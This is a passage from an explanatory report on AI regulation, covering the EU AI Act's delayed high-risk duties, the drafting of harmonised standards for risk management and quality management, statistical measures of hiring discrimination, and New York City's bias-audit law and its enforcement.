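Many systems on the market before the high-risk dates will be exempt from the new duties, which will apply to an older system only once its developer significantly changes the design. If one unit has been lawfully sold, later units of the same type and model are exempt too. A company could launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and keep selling it to private employers for years without an Article 9 process, as long as the design stayed the same. Most software changes often, so this exception should matter less over time, but it gives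 companies a reason to launch before the deadline and to describe later changes as minor. The rule for public authorities is stricter. If a city started using a benefit-fraud model in 2027, the developer and the city would have to comply by August 2030 even if nobody had changed the model.

### Did the delay only buy time?

The Omnibus postponed the high-risk requirements for listed uses, which were due to start on 2 August 2026, by 16 months. It postponed those for AI in regulated products by a year. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that they only give the EU more time. Raposo thinks the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, which a later deadline does not change.

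In the introductory recitals, lawmakers justify the delay by citing late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. They concluded that keeping the original date risked a significant and unjustified increase in costs. The open wording of the requirements strengthens this argument, because in August 2026 a small developer would have had to guess what "appropriate" accuracy meant, and might have had to redo its tests when a standard appeared.

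Raposo is largely right that the Omnibus changes to the core requirements are "cosmetic". Article 9 is unchanged, and the amendments to the other requirements mostly move provisions around or simplify paperwork for smaller companies. The changes for manufacturers are more substantial. Machinery has its own route, the definition of a safety component is clearer, and by August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product laws protect people well enough to limit the AI Act's duties. Developers of hiring tools gain little from the Omnibus except extra time.

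The delay leaves the people these systems assess with less protection. Discrimination and data protection law will still protect job applicants during 2027, but the AI Act will not yet require anyone to check a hiring tool for bias before selling it. The delay would be easier to defend if the extra time produced usable standards. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, according to European Parliament Research. The new dates apply whether or not the rest are ready, so if the standards are late again, lawmakers will face the same arguments for another postponement.

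## Writing technical standards for legal requirements

The standards that lawmakers are waiting for are part of a system the EU has used since 1985. Under its "New Approach", a product law contains only essential requirements, and standards bodies work out the technical details. A toy law, for example, can require that small parts must not choke a child, while a standard gives the size of the cylinder that testers use to decide whether a part is too small. Many of the AI Act's requirements have no agreed test yet. One is the requirement that a hiring tool's data be "sufficiently representative", so the standard's writers must either invent a test or leave developers to do it.

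### How a standard gains legal effect

The two European bodies writing the AI standards, CEN and CENELEC, are private organisations. Their members are the national standards bodies and electrotechnical committees of 34 countries, including several outside the EU. In June 2021 they set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21. The European Commission described the procedure in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. It runs as follows:

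1. The Commission sends the standards bodies a request that lists the legal requirements to cover. It sent its first AI request in May 2023, before the Act had passed, and replaced it in 2025. The subjects run from risk management and data quality to cybersecurity and conformity assessment.
2. Experts in JTC 21 write a draft and try to reach a consensus. They join through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend, explain the law and comment on drafts, but they don't write the text or vote.
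3. CEN and CENELEC open the draft to a public enquiry. Anyone can comment through a national standards body, and the national members vote.
4. The members hold a formal vote on the revised text. To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that AI Act drafts that win the enquiry vote may skip this one.
5. The Commission checks the finished standard against the Act and its own request.
6. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

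Citation gives the standard its legal effect, the presumption of conformity. Authorities must accept that a developer who follows the standard meets the requirements it covers, unless they can prove otherwise. A developer may comply in some other way, but must then show that its approach meets the requirements. For a small company, that could cost far more than buying the standard and following it. So even though the standard is voluntary, following it can easily become the normal way to comply.

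The Commission first wanted the AI standards by April 2025 and then by August 2025, but CEN and CENELEC missed both deadlines. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, their structure and scope, and how they fitted together. Problems this basic, two months before the first deadline, left the committee little chance of meeting it. CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* describes a later meeting at which the Commission stressed how urgently it needed the "long-overdue standards".

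### EN 18286, the first harmonised AI standard

EN 18286:2026, on quality management, was the first standard to reach the Official Journal, although it lost its first vote. The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce, reports that too few national members supported the draft when the public enquiry closed at the end of January 2026, both by number and when weighted by population. The enquiry brought in 1,288 comments. The draft's editor proposed responses, and the committee set aside five days in London in March for people who wanted a response reconsidered.

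The formal vote closed on 11 June. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July, and the Commission's decision to cite it took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert.

The standard took about eight and a half months to get from its failed vote to the Official Journal. At that pace, a draft whose enquiry ended in September 2026 would reach the Journal in June 2027, six months before the first high-risk duties begin. A company could rewrite its procedures in six months, but it might struggle to collect new training data and rebuild a product.

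EN 18286 covers Article 17, which requires companies to run a quality management system. Other standards are meant to cover Articles 9 to 15, which set requirements for the product itself. Because Article 17 requires procedures for managing risk, handling data and monitoring products after sale, EN 18286 also addresses these subjects, but only as matters of organisation. A company can use it to show that it has a sound procedure for testing accuracy, but not that its product is accurate enough.

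In the introduction to its 2025 request, the European Commission described the presumption of conformity as applying to Articles 9 to 15, which leaves out Article 17. But the Commission evidently believes that a standard can also give the presumption for Article 17, because it has assessed another standard for that purpose. A company that plans to rely on EN 18286 should still have a lawyer read the decision that cites it.

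No other AI Act standard appears to have followed EN 18286 into the Official Journal by early December 2026. The main drafts had reached these stages earlier in the year:

| Draft | Subject | Article | Stage in the first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | Public enquiry from May |
| prEN 18283 and prEN 18284 | Bias; quality of datasets | 10 | Due to reach the Commission by mid-June, before enquiry |
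| prEN ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging | 12, at least in part | Enquiry until February |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | 12 to 14 | With the Commission, before enquiry |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | 15 | About to go to the Commission in February |

A standard can be labelled "EN" without having legal effect. For example, Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists EN 18274:2026, a published European standard that sets out what professional AI ethicists should know and be able to do. A company that hires an ethicist who meets this standard gains no presumption of conformity.

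### Why an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is not enough

Many companies already hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for the way they manage AI. The certificate gives them no presumption of conformity with Article 17 because the Commission has not cited the standard.

The Commission considered using ISO/IEC 42001 but ruled it unsuitable. It found "foundational differences" between the standard and the Act in their concepts of risk and the purposes of their management systems.

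ISO's management standards usually define risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. For a company that sells exam-marking software, the possible loss of its biggest customer is such a risk. The Act addresses harm to other people, such as a student whom the software wrongly fails. ISO/IEC 42001 does require organisations to assess how their AI affects individuals and society, so a certified company should not have overlooked the student. But the company sets its own objectives for the management system, and they need not match the Act's, whereas EN 18286 starts from the legal requirements.

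CEN and CENELEC may adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard, although ETUC notes that nobody intends to harmonise it under the AI Act. They put it out to enquiry until 12 February 2026. If they adopt it, a salesperson could truthfully tell a hospital that a product's maker follows a European standard on AI management, and the hospital might wrongly conclude that the maker is presumed to comply with the Act. A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 still benefits somewhat, because it probably has many of the policies, roles and records that EN 18286 requires and can concentrate on the gaps.

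### What the draft risk standard asks a developer to do

The draft on risk management, prEN 18228, matters more for product safety. Suppose a company sells software that analyses emergency calls and recommends which patients should get an ambulance first, a use the Act lists as high-risk. Before analysing any particular danger, its managers would adopt a policy for deciding which risks are acceptable, appoint competent staff, write a risk management plan and open a file for the results.

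The company would then establish the software's intended purpose. Under the definition that CEN-CENELEC took from the Act, this depends on everything the company has published or documented about the product, including its advertising. If a brochure promises that the software works in any language, the company can't limit its analysis to English, even if the manual mentions only English.

Reasonably foreseeable misuse comes next. It can be deliberate or accidental, and it can involve other AI systems. An understaffed control room might let the software close low-priority calls without anyone checking them. Another might feed the software calls through a translation tool that turns "I can't breathe" into "I feel unwell".

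The draft then breaks each danger into a hazard, a risk scenario, a hazardous situation and a harm. For the ambulance software, these might be:

- the software has trouble understanding slurred speech (hazard)
- someone who is having a stroke calls while alone, and the software gives the call a low priority (risk scenario)
- the patient waits at home while ambulances go elsewhere (hazardous situation)
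- the patient suffers brain damage that faster treatment would have prevented (harm)

Separating them helps the company see where it could intervene. It could retrain the software on slurred speech, or it could have a dispatcher ring back every low-priority caller within five minutes, which would shorten the wait even if the software kept making the mistake.

To estimate the risk, the company considers how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. Suppose the control room takes 2,000 life-threatening calls a year and the software gives 3% of them too low a priority. That makes 60 dangerous mistakes a year. The company compares this figure with its risk acceptability criteria.

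The draft has a separate part on testing, which covers a test plan, real-world trials, and monitoring and reporting of the tests. For this product, a trial in a working control room could reveal problems that tests on recordings would miss, such as dispatchers who stop listening carefully because they trust the ranking.

The company then chooses controls, following a set order of preference, and verifies that they work. Suppose it programs the software to send every call with slurred speech or breathing trouble straight to a dispatcher, and this cuts the mistakes from 60 to 20. Those 20 are the residual risk, which the company evaluates again. It should also check whether the extra calls overload the dispatchers and delay other callers.

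The draft has a separate step for the overall residual risk, because several acceptable risks can add up to an unacceptable one. The company might accept 20 mistakes a year from poor speech recognition, 15 from bad translations and 10 from computer failures, but decide that a total of 45 is too many. The last step is a review of the whole process, and the company keeps collecting information after the product goes on sale.

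A company can't yet apply all of the draft, even voluntarily, because it incorporates parts of prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight and is also unfinished. If the committee changes one document, it may have to revise the other.

### How much risk is acceptable

The draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels", and its demand for objective criteria limits developers less than it might seem to. Suppose that, without the software, dispatchers give 4% of life-threatening calls too low a priority, or 80 a year. Three companies with identical software could set different limits:

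| Company's limit | Mistakes allowed per year | Software alone (60 mistakes) | With the added control (20 mistakes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than dispatchers | 80 | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| No more than half as many mistakes as dispatchers | 40 | Unacceptable | Acceptable |
| No more than 1 in 200 life-threatening calls | 10 | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |

All three limits are objective, since any tester who checked them would get the same answer. Article 9 would still push the first company to add the control if that is technically feasible, even though its software already passes. The choice of limit matters most when no further improvement is possible. Two of these companies would then sell a product that misjudges 20 life-threatening calls a year, and the third would keep it off the market.

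Developers must take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art", which should rule out the most careless limits. However, there may be no acknowledged state of the art for a new kind of product. An annex also discusses the evidence behind the criteria but, like the annex on fundamental rights, is only informative.

The committee has good reasons to avoid fixed levels. The standard has to work for exam marking as well as ambulances, and no single figure could suit both. ISO 14971, the long-established standard for managing the risks of medical devices, also lets manufacturers set the levels. But outside bodies check many medical devices before sale, and regulators have decades of experience with similar products. Most developers of AI for the Act's listed uses will assess their own products, with very little experience to draw on.

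The Commission may find it hard to approve the current draft. It plans to review the standards against a checklist agreed with CEN-CENELEC. Under the checklist, a standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible and show compliance in an objectively verifiable way. The ambulance companies' tests would be reproducible, but the choice between 80, 40 and 10 mistakes looks fairly arbitrary. If the Commission cites the standard without changing this, a developer could set a generous limit, follow every step and claim the presumption of conformity. An authority that thought 20 mistakes too many would have to prove that the developer had broken the law.

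Article 41 of the Act also allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications", which could set limits for particular uses. In its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said it had no plans to write them, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. It also said it might issue guidance to fill gaps while the standards were late.

### Are private bodies making political choices?

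Deciding how many misjudged emergency calls to accept is partly a political choice, because it weighs the patients the software fails against those it helps. When the Ombudsman opened an inquiry into the AI standards in September 2025, her office made a similar point, saying that CEN and CENELEC would have to address "broader discretionary choices" about the design and use of high-risk systems, as well as technical matters (International Ombudsman Institute, *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*). Critics think elected lawmakers should make such choices.

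The inquiry followed a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. The group alleged that a few large companies dominated the work on AI standards and that the public couldn't find out whom the experts represented.

The evidence for secrecy is strong. JTC 21's online platform shows which national standards body appointed each expert, but not who employs them. Under the code of conduct, participants may not reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent when they use information from outside the official minutes. CEN and CENELEC also restrict working documents to participating bodies. When the campaigners asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations and one working group's minutes, it replied that it didn't have them.

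It is harder to tell whether large companies dominate. JTC 21 surveyed its participants in spring 2025, and according to the Commission, the results show that more than half of the experts come from civil society, public authorities and academia or are "independents". But only 146 of the 195 eligible people replied, and ETUC's newsletter cautions that they may not be representative. If just over half of the respondents (74) belonged to these groups and all 49 people who didn't reply worked in industry, the share would be 38%. The result also depends on who counts as independent. The complaint asked for consultants to disclose their clients, because a consultant who appears independent may be working for a technology company.

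The number of experts is also a poor measure of influence, since standards take years to write and a large company can pay an engineer to attend every meeting. The EU gives grants to four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions. The trade union confederation, ETUC, gets an average of €366,000 a year, which has to cover its work on standards of every kind. The environmental coalition, ECOS, gets €833,000 but mostly just monitors the AI work.

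Some of these groups do hold important positions. Small Business Standards leads the working group on the risk and quality management standards, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. The complaint is therefore overstated, although small businesses that sell AI also have an interest in lenient standards.

The Commission defends industry's role by saying that nobody else has enough technical expertise and that companies are the standards' main users. It rejected applying the conflict-of-interest rules it uses for its own expert groups, because they would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider. The need for expertise is a good reason to have engineers design the tests. Someone who has built ambulance software will know how to measure its mistakes, but has no special authority to decide how many the public should tolerate.

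Human rights expertise is a different problem, since companies don't have much of it either. The European Commission (2025) acknowledged that including fundamental rights in a product safety law might appear to be a new challenge for standards, but noted that its request told CEN and CENELEC to gather the relevant expertise. The two bodies also have an agreement with the EU's rights agency. These steps may improve the drafts, but the national standards bodies still cast the votes.

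The Commission's other main defence is that public institutions make the final decision on standards. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and stressed the Commission's duty to monitor how standards bodies write them. Seven Commission officials now follow JTC 21, and the Commission's own staff will review the finished standards. Even after citation, the European Parliament or a member state can object, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

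The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, largely accepted this defence. In her decision of 25 November 2026, summarised in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that its review of the standards was meaningful. But an Ombudsman's role is to judge how well an institution does its job, which does not include judging whether lawmakers were right to leave so much to standards.

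The Commission's review is weakest on the questions that involve the most political choice. By its own account, the Commission can't interfere in a standard's technical content if the standards bodies have followed the procedure and the text matches the law. That gives it a firm basis for rejecting a standard that contradicts a clear requirement. But a strict standard, a lenient one, and one that leaves the choice to developers could all match Article 9's words "judged to be acceptable".

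In her April letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), Anjinho pressed the Commission on transparency and pointed out a gap in the case law. The Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that the public interest requires disclosure of finished harmonised standards, but it did not decide whether the same applies to minutes and lists of participants. The Commission thinks it doesn't, because a draft has no legal effect before it is cited. It also argues that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which make money by selling standards.

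In her decision, Anjinho encouraged the Commission to push the standards bodies to be more open and made several suggestions, which the Commission is free to ignore. The commercial argument has some force for draft texts, since fewer people might buy a standard if they could read a nearly identical draft for free. It is much weaker for a list of the experts and their employers, since the list is not a substitute for the standard.

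## Measuring discrimination: a worked example

The committee writing the European standard on bias has to decide how developers should measure discrimination. US agencies faced the same problem in hiring decades ago and settled on a numerical threshold, so hiring is a good test of how far measurement can help make a principle enforceable.

US law forbids an employer to reject a woman because she is a woman, and it also restricts tests that look neutral but reject women much more often than men. The employer can use such a test only if it is related to the job and the business needs it. Lawyers call the unequal effect disparate impact, or adverse impact. Software can easily cause it without any data on sex, for example by marking down applicants with career gaps.

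### Two measures of the same gap

Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply to a company, and an AI tool selects 150 of the men and 110 of the women for interviews. The selection rate is the share of a group that is selected, here 30% for men and 22% for women. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. For women, it is 22 divided by 30, or 0.73.

Since 1978, federal guidelines have included a four-fifths guideline, under which agencies generally treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The guideline does not define discrimination, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, has called it "merely a rule of thumb" (quoted in Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, *Auditing the Audits*, 2025). A company whose tool has a ratio of 0.73 can still defend it as necessary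 for the job, and a company can lose in court even if the ratio is 0.85.

The impact ratio doesn't show whether the gap could be due to chance. To test that, a statistician compares the gap with the variation that chance alone would typically produce, called the standard error. Overall, the tool passed 260 of 1,000 applicants, or 26%. If sex made no difference, the standard error of the gap would be √(0.26 × 0.74 × (1/500 + 1/500)), or about 2.8 percentage points. The actual gap of 8 points is about 2.9 times that, a multiple called z. A gap at least this big, in either direction, would arise by chance about four times in 1,000. US courts often treat a z above about two as a sign that chance is an unlikely explanation.

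The two measures can disagree, as they do for two of these three employers:

| Applicants of each sex | Men passed | Women passed | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 150 (30%) | 110 (22%) | 0.73 | 2.9 |
| 50 | 15 (30%) | 11 (22%) | 0.73 | 0.9 |
| 10,000 | 3,000 (30%) | 2,700 (27%) | 0.90 | 4.7 |

The employer with 50 applicants of each sex falls below the four-fifths guideline, but chance would produce a gap that large more than a third of the time. If its tool had passed one more woman, the ratio would have been exactly 0.8, which meets the guideline. The employer with 10,000 applicants of each sex meets it comfortably, although its tool passed 300 fewer women than men, a gap that chance almost certainly doesn't explain.

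An agency that relies on the impact ratio will therefore investigate some small employers whose results are due to chance. If it requires statistical significance instead, it will rarely catch a small employer whose tool is biased, because 50 applicants of each sex are too few to prove it. Someone has to decide whether it is worse to suspect a blameless employer or to leave a rejected applicant without a case, and that is a legal and moral choice that more data can't settle.

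The impact ratio also depends on which outcome the company counts. A tool that passes 98% of men and 90% of women has a ratio of 0.92, which looks fine, but it rejects women five times as often as men. Counting those who pass makes sense in hiring, where most applicants fail. But the benefit-fraud model discussed earlier flags only a few people, so an assessor who compared the shares it did not flag would miss a tenfold difference in wrongful flags.

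### Why fairness measures conflict

Selection rates take no account of who can do the job. Other measures do, and they lead to a different problem.

Suppose another company has 100 male and 100 female applicants, of whom 50 men and 20 women could do the job. These shares are called base rates. They might differ because the company found most of the men through a specialist training course and most of the women through a general jobs site. The company's tool makes errors at the same rate for both sexes. It passes 80% of the people who could do the job and 20% of those who couldn't.

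| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Could do the job | 50 | 20 |
| Could do the job and passed | 40 | 16 |
| Couldn't do the job | 50 | 80 |
| Couldn't do the job but passed | 10 | 16 |
| Share of those passed who could do the job | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 32 (50%) |

The last row shows the tool's predictive value. A manager can trust a pass much more if the applicant is a man, even though the tool's error rates are the same for men and women. A manager who notices this may start to discount the women's results.

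The company could try to raise the women's predictive value to 80%. If the tool still passed the same 16 capable women, it could pass only four women who couldn't do the job. That is 5% of such women, compared with 20% of such men, so the error rates would no longer be equal.

This isn't a quirk of the chosen numbers. If *p* is a group's base rate, *t* the share of capable people who pass and *f* the share of other people who pass, then:

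predictive value = *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

If *t* and *f* are the same for both groups but *p* is not, the predictive values must differ. The exceptions are trivial (a tool that never passes anyone capable) or unrealistic (a tool that never passes anyone who can't do the job). Chouldechova published a similar proof in 2017, a year after Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a related result.

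Equal selection rates would conflict with both other measures. The women's impact ratio is 0.64 with equal error rates and 0.4 with equal predictive value. To reach a ratio of 1, the tool would have to pass 50 women, at least 30 of whom couldn't do the job.

An employer paying for interviews will probably care most about predictive value. A capable woman will care about her chance of passing, so she has more reason to want equal error rates. Someone who thinks the base rates differ because women were kept off the training course may want equal selection rates, at least until access to the course improves. The base rates may also be wrong, because companies usually learn who "could do the job" from managers' ratings, which can be biased.

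This company couldn't set a separate pass mark for each sex, because US law has barred employers from doing so since 1991. It could look for a less biased way to measure ability, or advertise to more women who have taken the course.

### Can a number decide a case in Europe?

EU equality law has a similar concept called indirect discrimination. An employer may not use a neutral practice that puts one group at a particular disadvantage unless the practice passes a proportionality test. But EU law has no equivalent of the four-fifths guideline.

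Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, argue that a developer cannot fix this just by choosing a threshold. A court has to decide whom to compare (all applicants or only qualified ones, for example), how large the disadvantage has to be, which evidence to accept, and whether the employer's reasons justify the result. Courts have answered these questions differently from case to case, so no developer can program a test that settles in advance whether a tool is lawful.

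The EU Court of Justice's judgment in *Seymour-Smith* (1999) shows how flexible the law is. Under a British rule, employees needed two years' service before they could claim unfair dismissal, and 77.4% of men met this condition against 68.9% of women, an impact ratio of 0.89. The court thought that this difference was not, on its face, large enough to show discrimination, but added that a smaller gap could be evidence of discrimination if it persisted over a long period. A developer therefore cannot assume that a ratio of 0.89 is safe.

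The choice of comparison can reverse a result. Suppose the 500 men and 500 women in the first example had applied for two different jobs:

| Job | Men passed | Women passed |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 100 of 250 (40%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |
| Design | 50 of 250 (20%) | 90 of 450 (20%) |
| Both | 150 of 500 (30%) | 110 of 500 (22%) |

The tool treats men and women identically within each job. The overall ratio is still 0.73 because most women applied for design, which was harder to get. Comparing applicants within each job seems right if the women freely chose design, but it would hide the problem if the company's advertisements steered them away from sales.

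Wachter and colleagues propose that companies routinely report a statistic called conditional demographic disparity, which checks whether a group makes up a larger share of the people rejected than of the people accepted, within categories such as the job applied for. Judges would then have consistent evidence, but would still decide what it meant.

One reply is that a tool has to apply some cut-off long before a judge sees a case. If the law sets no figure, the company will pick its own or not measure at all. A number can serve as a warning that requires the company to investigate and explain itself, while a court keeps the final decision. The four-fifths guideline is supposed to work this way.

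The reply is convincing as long as everyone treats the number as a warning. But companies have good reason to aim for 0.8 and stop there, and an authority short of staff may let them. The argument that numbers can't decide cases is therefore still useful to an applicant to an employer with a ratio of 0.81.

### New York City's bias audits

In 2021 New York City passed Local Law 144, the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. It has applied since July 2023. An employer or employment agency that uses a covered tool to screen candidates or choose people for promotion must do three things:

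1. It must have an independent auditor test the tool every year for differences by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.
2. It must post a summary of the results, including the impact ratios, on its website.
3. It must tell candidates in the city that it uses the tool, what the tool assesses, and how to ask for an alternative. It doesn't have to grant an alternative unless another law requires one.

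Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. However, the law sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.73, or even 0.3, complies as long as it publishes the figure. A rejected applicant may then be able to use that figure as evidence in a lawsuit under federal law.

The duties fall on employers and agencies, even though most employers lease their tools. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) explains that the city has power over employers in its area but not over developers based elsewhere. The law therefore places no duty on the developer, whereas Colorado's included a duty of care that the state has since dropped. An employer may not have the data or software access that an auditor needs, so it depends on the developer to cooperate. The city lets employers that use the same model pool their data for an audit, which makes the process easier for everyone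 but can make the results less informative.

### What an impact ratio can hide

*Auditing the Audits* covers the 116 audits, contained in 44 reports, that its research team could find up to early November 2024. Gerchick and colleagues conclude that these audits are inadequate as evaluations of bias, partly because of how the law defines the numbers.

Many tools give each candidate a score instead of passing or rejecting them. For these, the audit compares the shares of each group that score above the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and these are 15 men and five women, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.33, which the audit doesn't have to include.

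Pooling can also hide large differences. Suppose a tool passes 40 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women for an engineering job, and 20 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women for a nursing job. Each job has an impact ratio of 0.5, against women in engineering and against men in nursing. Across both jobs, the tool passes 60 of 200 men and 60 of 200 women, a ratio of 1. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticises the city's guidance because its worked example appears to merge data from different jobs and even different employers. The study recommends measuring each position separately, as employment standards already do elsewhere.

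Another problem is that many applicants don't state their race or sex. Suppose an audit finds that a tool passed 60 of 200 men and 54 of 200 women, a ratio of 0.9. Another 50 men and 50 women left the question blank, and the tool passed 15 of those men and five of those women. With everyone included, the ratio would be 0.79. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often determine whether a tool met the four-fifths guideline.

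Auditors may also leave out any racial or ethnic group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This is statistically reasonable because a ratio based on a handful of people can vary widely by chance. But if 15 Native American applicants in a pool of 1,000 all failed, the published audit could omit them. Wright and colleagues found that reports omitted 20% of impact ratios on these grounds, mostly for Indigenous groups.

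### Why a missing audit doesn't prove a breach

To find out how many employers were complying, Wright and colleagues drew a random sample of 391 from a list made up mainly of companies that had recently hired Cornell University graduates. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, 155 students searched the employers' websites and their LinkedIn and Indeed pages as if looking for a job, for up to 30 minutes per employer. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask whether they had missed anything.

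They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%). Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, the figures were 14 and 12. Only 11 employers in the whole sample had published both.

It is tempting to conclude that 95% of employers were breaking the law. The study does not show this, because an outsider can't tell which employers the law covers. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance" and list seven possible reasons for finding nothing:

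| Possible reason | Would it be a breach? |
|---|---|
| The employer uses no such tool | No |
| It has decided that the law doesn't cover its tool | Only if it is wrong |
| It has never heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers its tool |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It has an audit but keeps it private | Yes, if it is using the tool |
| It sends the notice by email or post | No, for the notice |
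| It posted the documents where few people would look | Probably, because the audit summary must be conspicuous |

Employers have a lot of room to decide that the law doesn't cover them. It applies only if a tool "substantially assists" or replaces a human decision. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two employers lease the same software. One gives the software's score 50% of the weight, an interview 30% and references 20%, so it needs an audit. The other gives the score 45% and the interview 55%, so it doesn't need one unless it lets the score overrule people. Applicants can't see these weights. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

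Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that employers published were below 0.8, but employers with bad results have a strong reason to keep them private. A year of maximum daily fines for a single violation comes to $547,500, and a federal discrimination case can cost much more. In a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market have ratios below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had removed a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began searching, though it may have done so because it stopped using the tool in New York.

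The published ratios therefore can't show how fair hiring software is in general or whether the law has reduced discrimination. The study also has limits. It covered only the law's first few months, its employers mostly hired for professional jobs, and the students didn't apply for anything, so they couldn't see notices sent only to applicants.

Wright and colleagues recommend basing the law's scope on what a tool is for, rather than on how much weight an employer says it gives the result. That would remove most of the uncertainty, but it would also require audits from some employers that barely use the scores. They also suggest a public repository for audits and a minimum impact ratio. A minimum on its own might make employers even more eager to hide bad results, so it would work better alongside a repository and real checks.

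### The State Comptroller's audit of enforcement

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, reports that the Comptroller found enforcement "ineffective".

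The auditors interviewed officials, read the department's policies and called the city's 311 helpline, pretending to have a complaint about a hiring tool. Three-quarters of these calls never reached the department. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* (Timko and Schmidt) adds that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law. The department had received only two complaints about hiring tools, according to Hoodline (2026), a local news site. Since so many test calls failed to get through, this low number is very weak evidence that employers were complying.

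The auditors also rechecked the department's review of 32 companies. The department had found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 potential violations, involving matters such as the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the people who did them and the public posting of results. The summaries don't show how many companies were involved, so the count doesn't mean that 17 of the 32 broke the law. All 32 had published audits, so the comparison is good evidence that the department missed defects in published audits, but not evidence about employers that had published none.

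Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave the department no power to investigate proactively, whereas the Comptroller concluded that it could do so but rarely did. Timko and Schmidt report that the department blamed limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising to handle complaints better and check bias audits more closely. It refused to look into why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the potential violations that the auditors had found. Those refusals matter most, because applicants who don't know that a tool rejected them have no reason to complain.

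### What changed in 2026

The department has since become more ambitious. It has more money and staff, a new research division, and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), another law firm summary, WilmerHale expects more aggressive enforcement and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. The city also passed a law ordering a study of how such tools affect employees (New York City Council, *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report*), and a bill introduced in May would create an AI office with its own complaints portal.

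Federal policy has moved the other way. On 9 June the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the EEOC's approach to disparate impact, including the 1978 guidelines that contain the four-fifths guideline, was unconstitutional. Courts don't have to follow this opinion, but federal agencies generally do. The government's personnel office removed references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations, effective 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that by October the EEOC had asked the White House to review its plan to withdraw the guidelines. The official agenda projected a final rule in November, but the EEOC does not appear to have issued one by early December.

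Withdrawing the guidelines would not make disparate impact lawful, because Congress wrote the ban into the Civil Rights Act in 1991. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) advises employers to keep monitoring for it. But a ratio of 0.73 would no longer trigger a presumption at the EEOC, and an applicant would have to rely more on significance tests and expert witnesses, which cost far more than calculating a ratio.

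New York's audits face a more technical problem. The city's rules take their race and sex categories from the EEO-1, a form that employers must file with the EEOC. The EEOC (2026) proposed in July to abolish the form, and Hsu (2026) reported on 8 December that the commission had voted 2–1 to end the data collection. Once the change takes effect, an employer could argue that its auditor has no categories left to compare. The city could prevent that argument by listing the categories in its own rules.

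## Using the NIST AI Risk Management Framework

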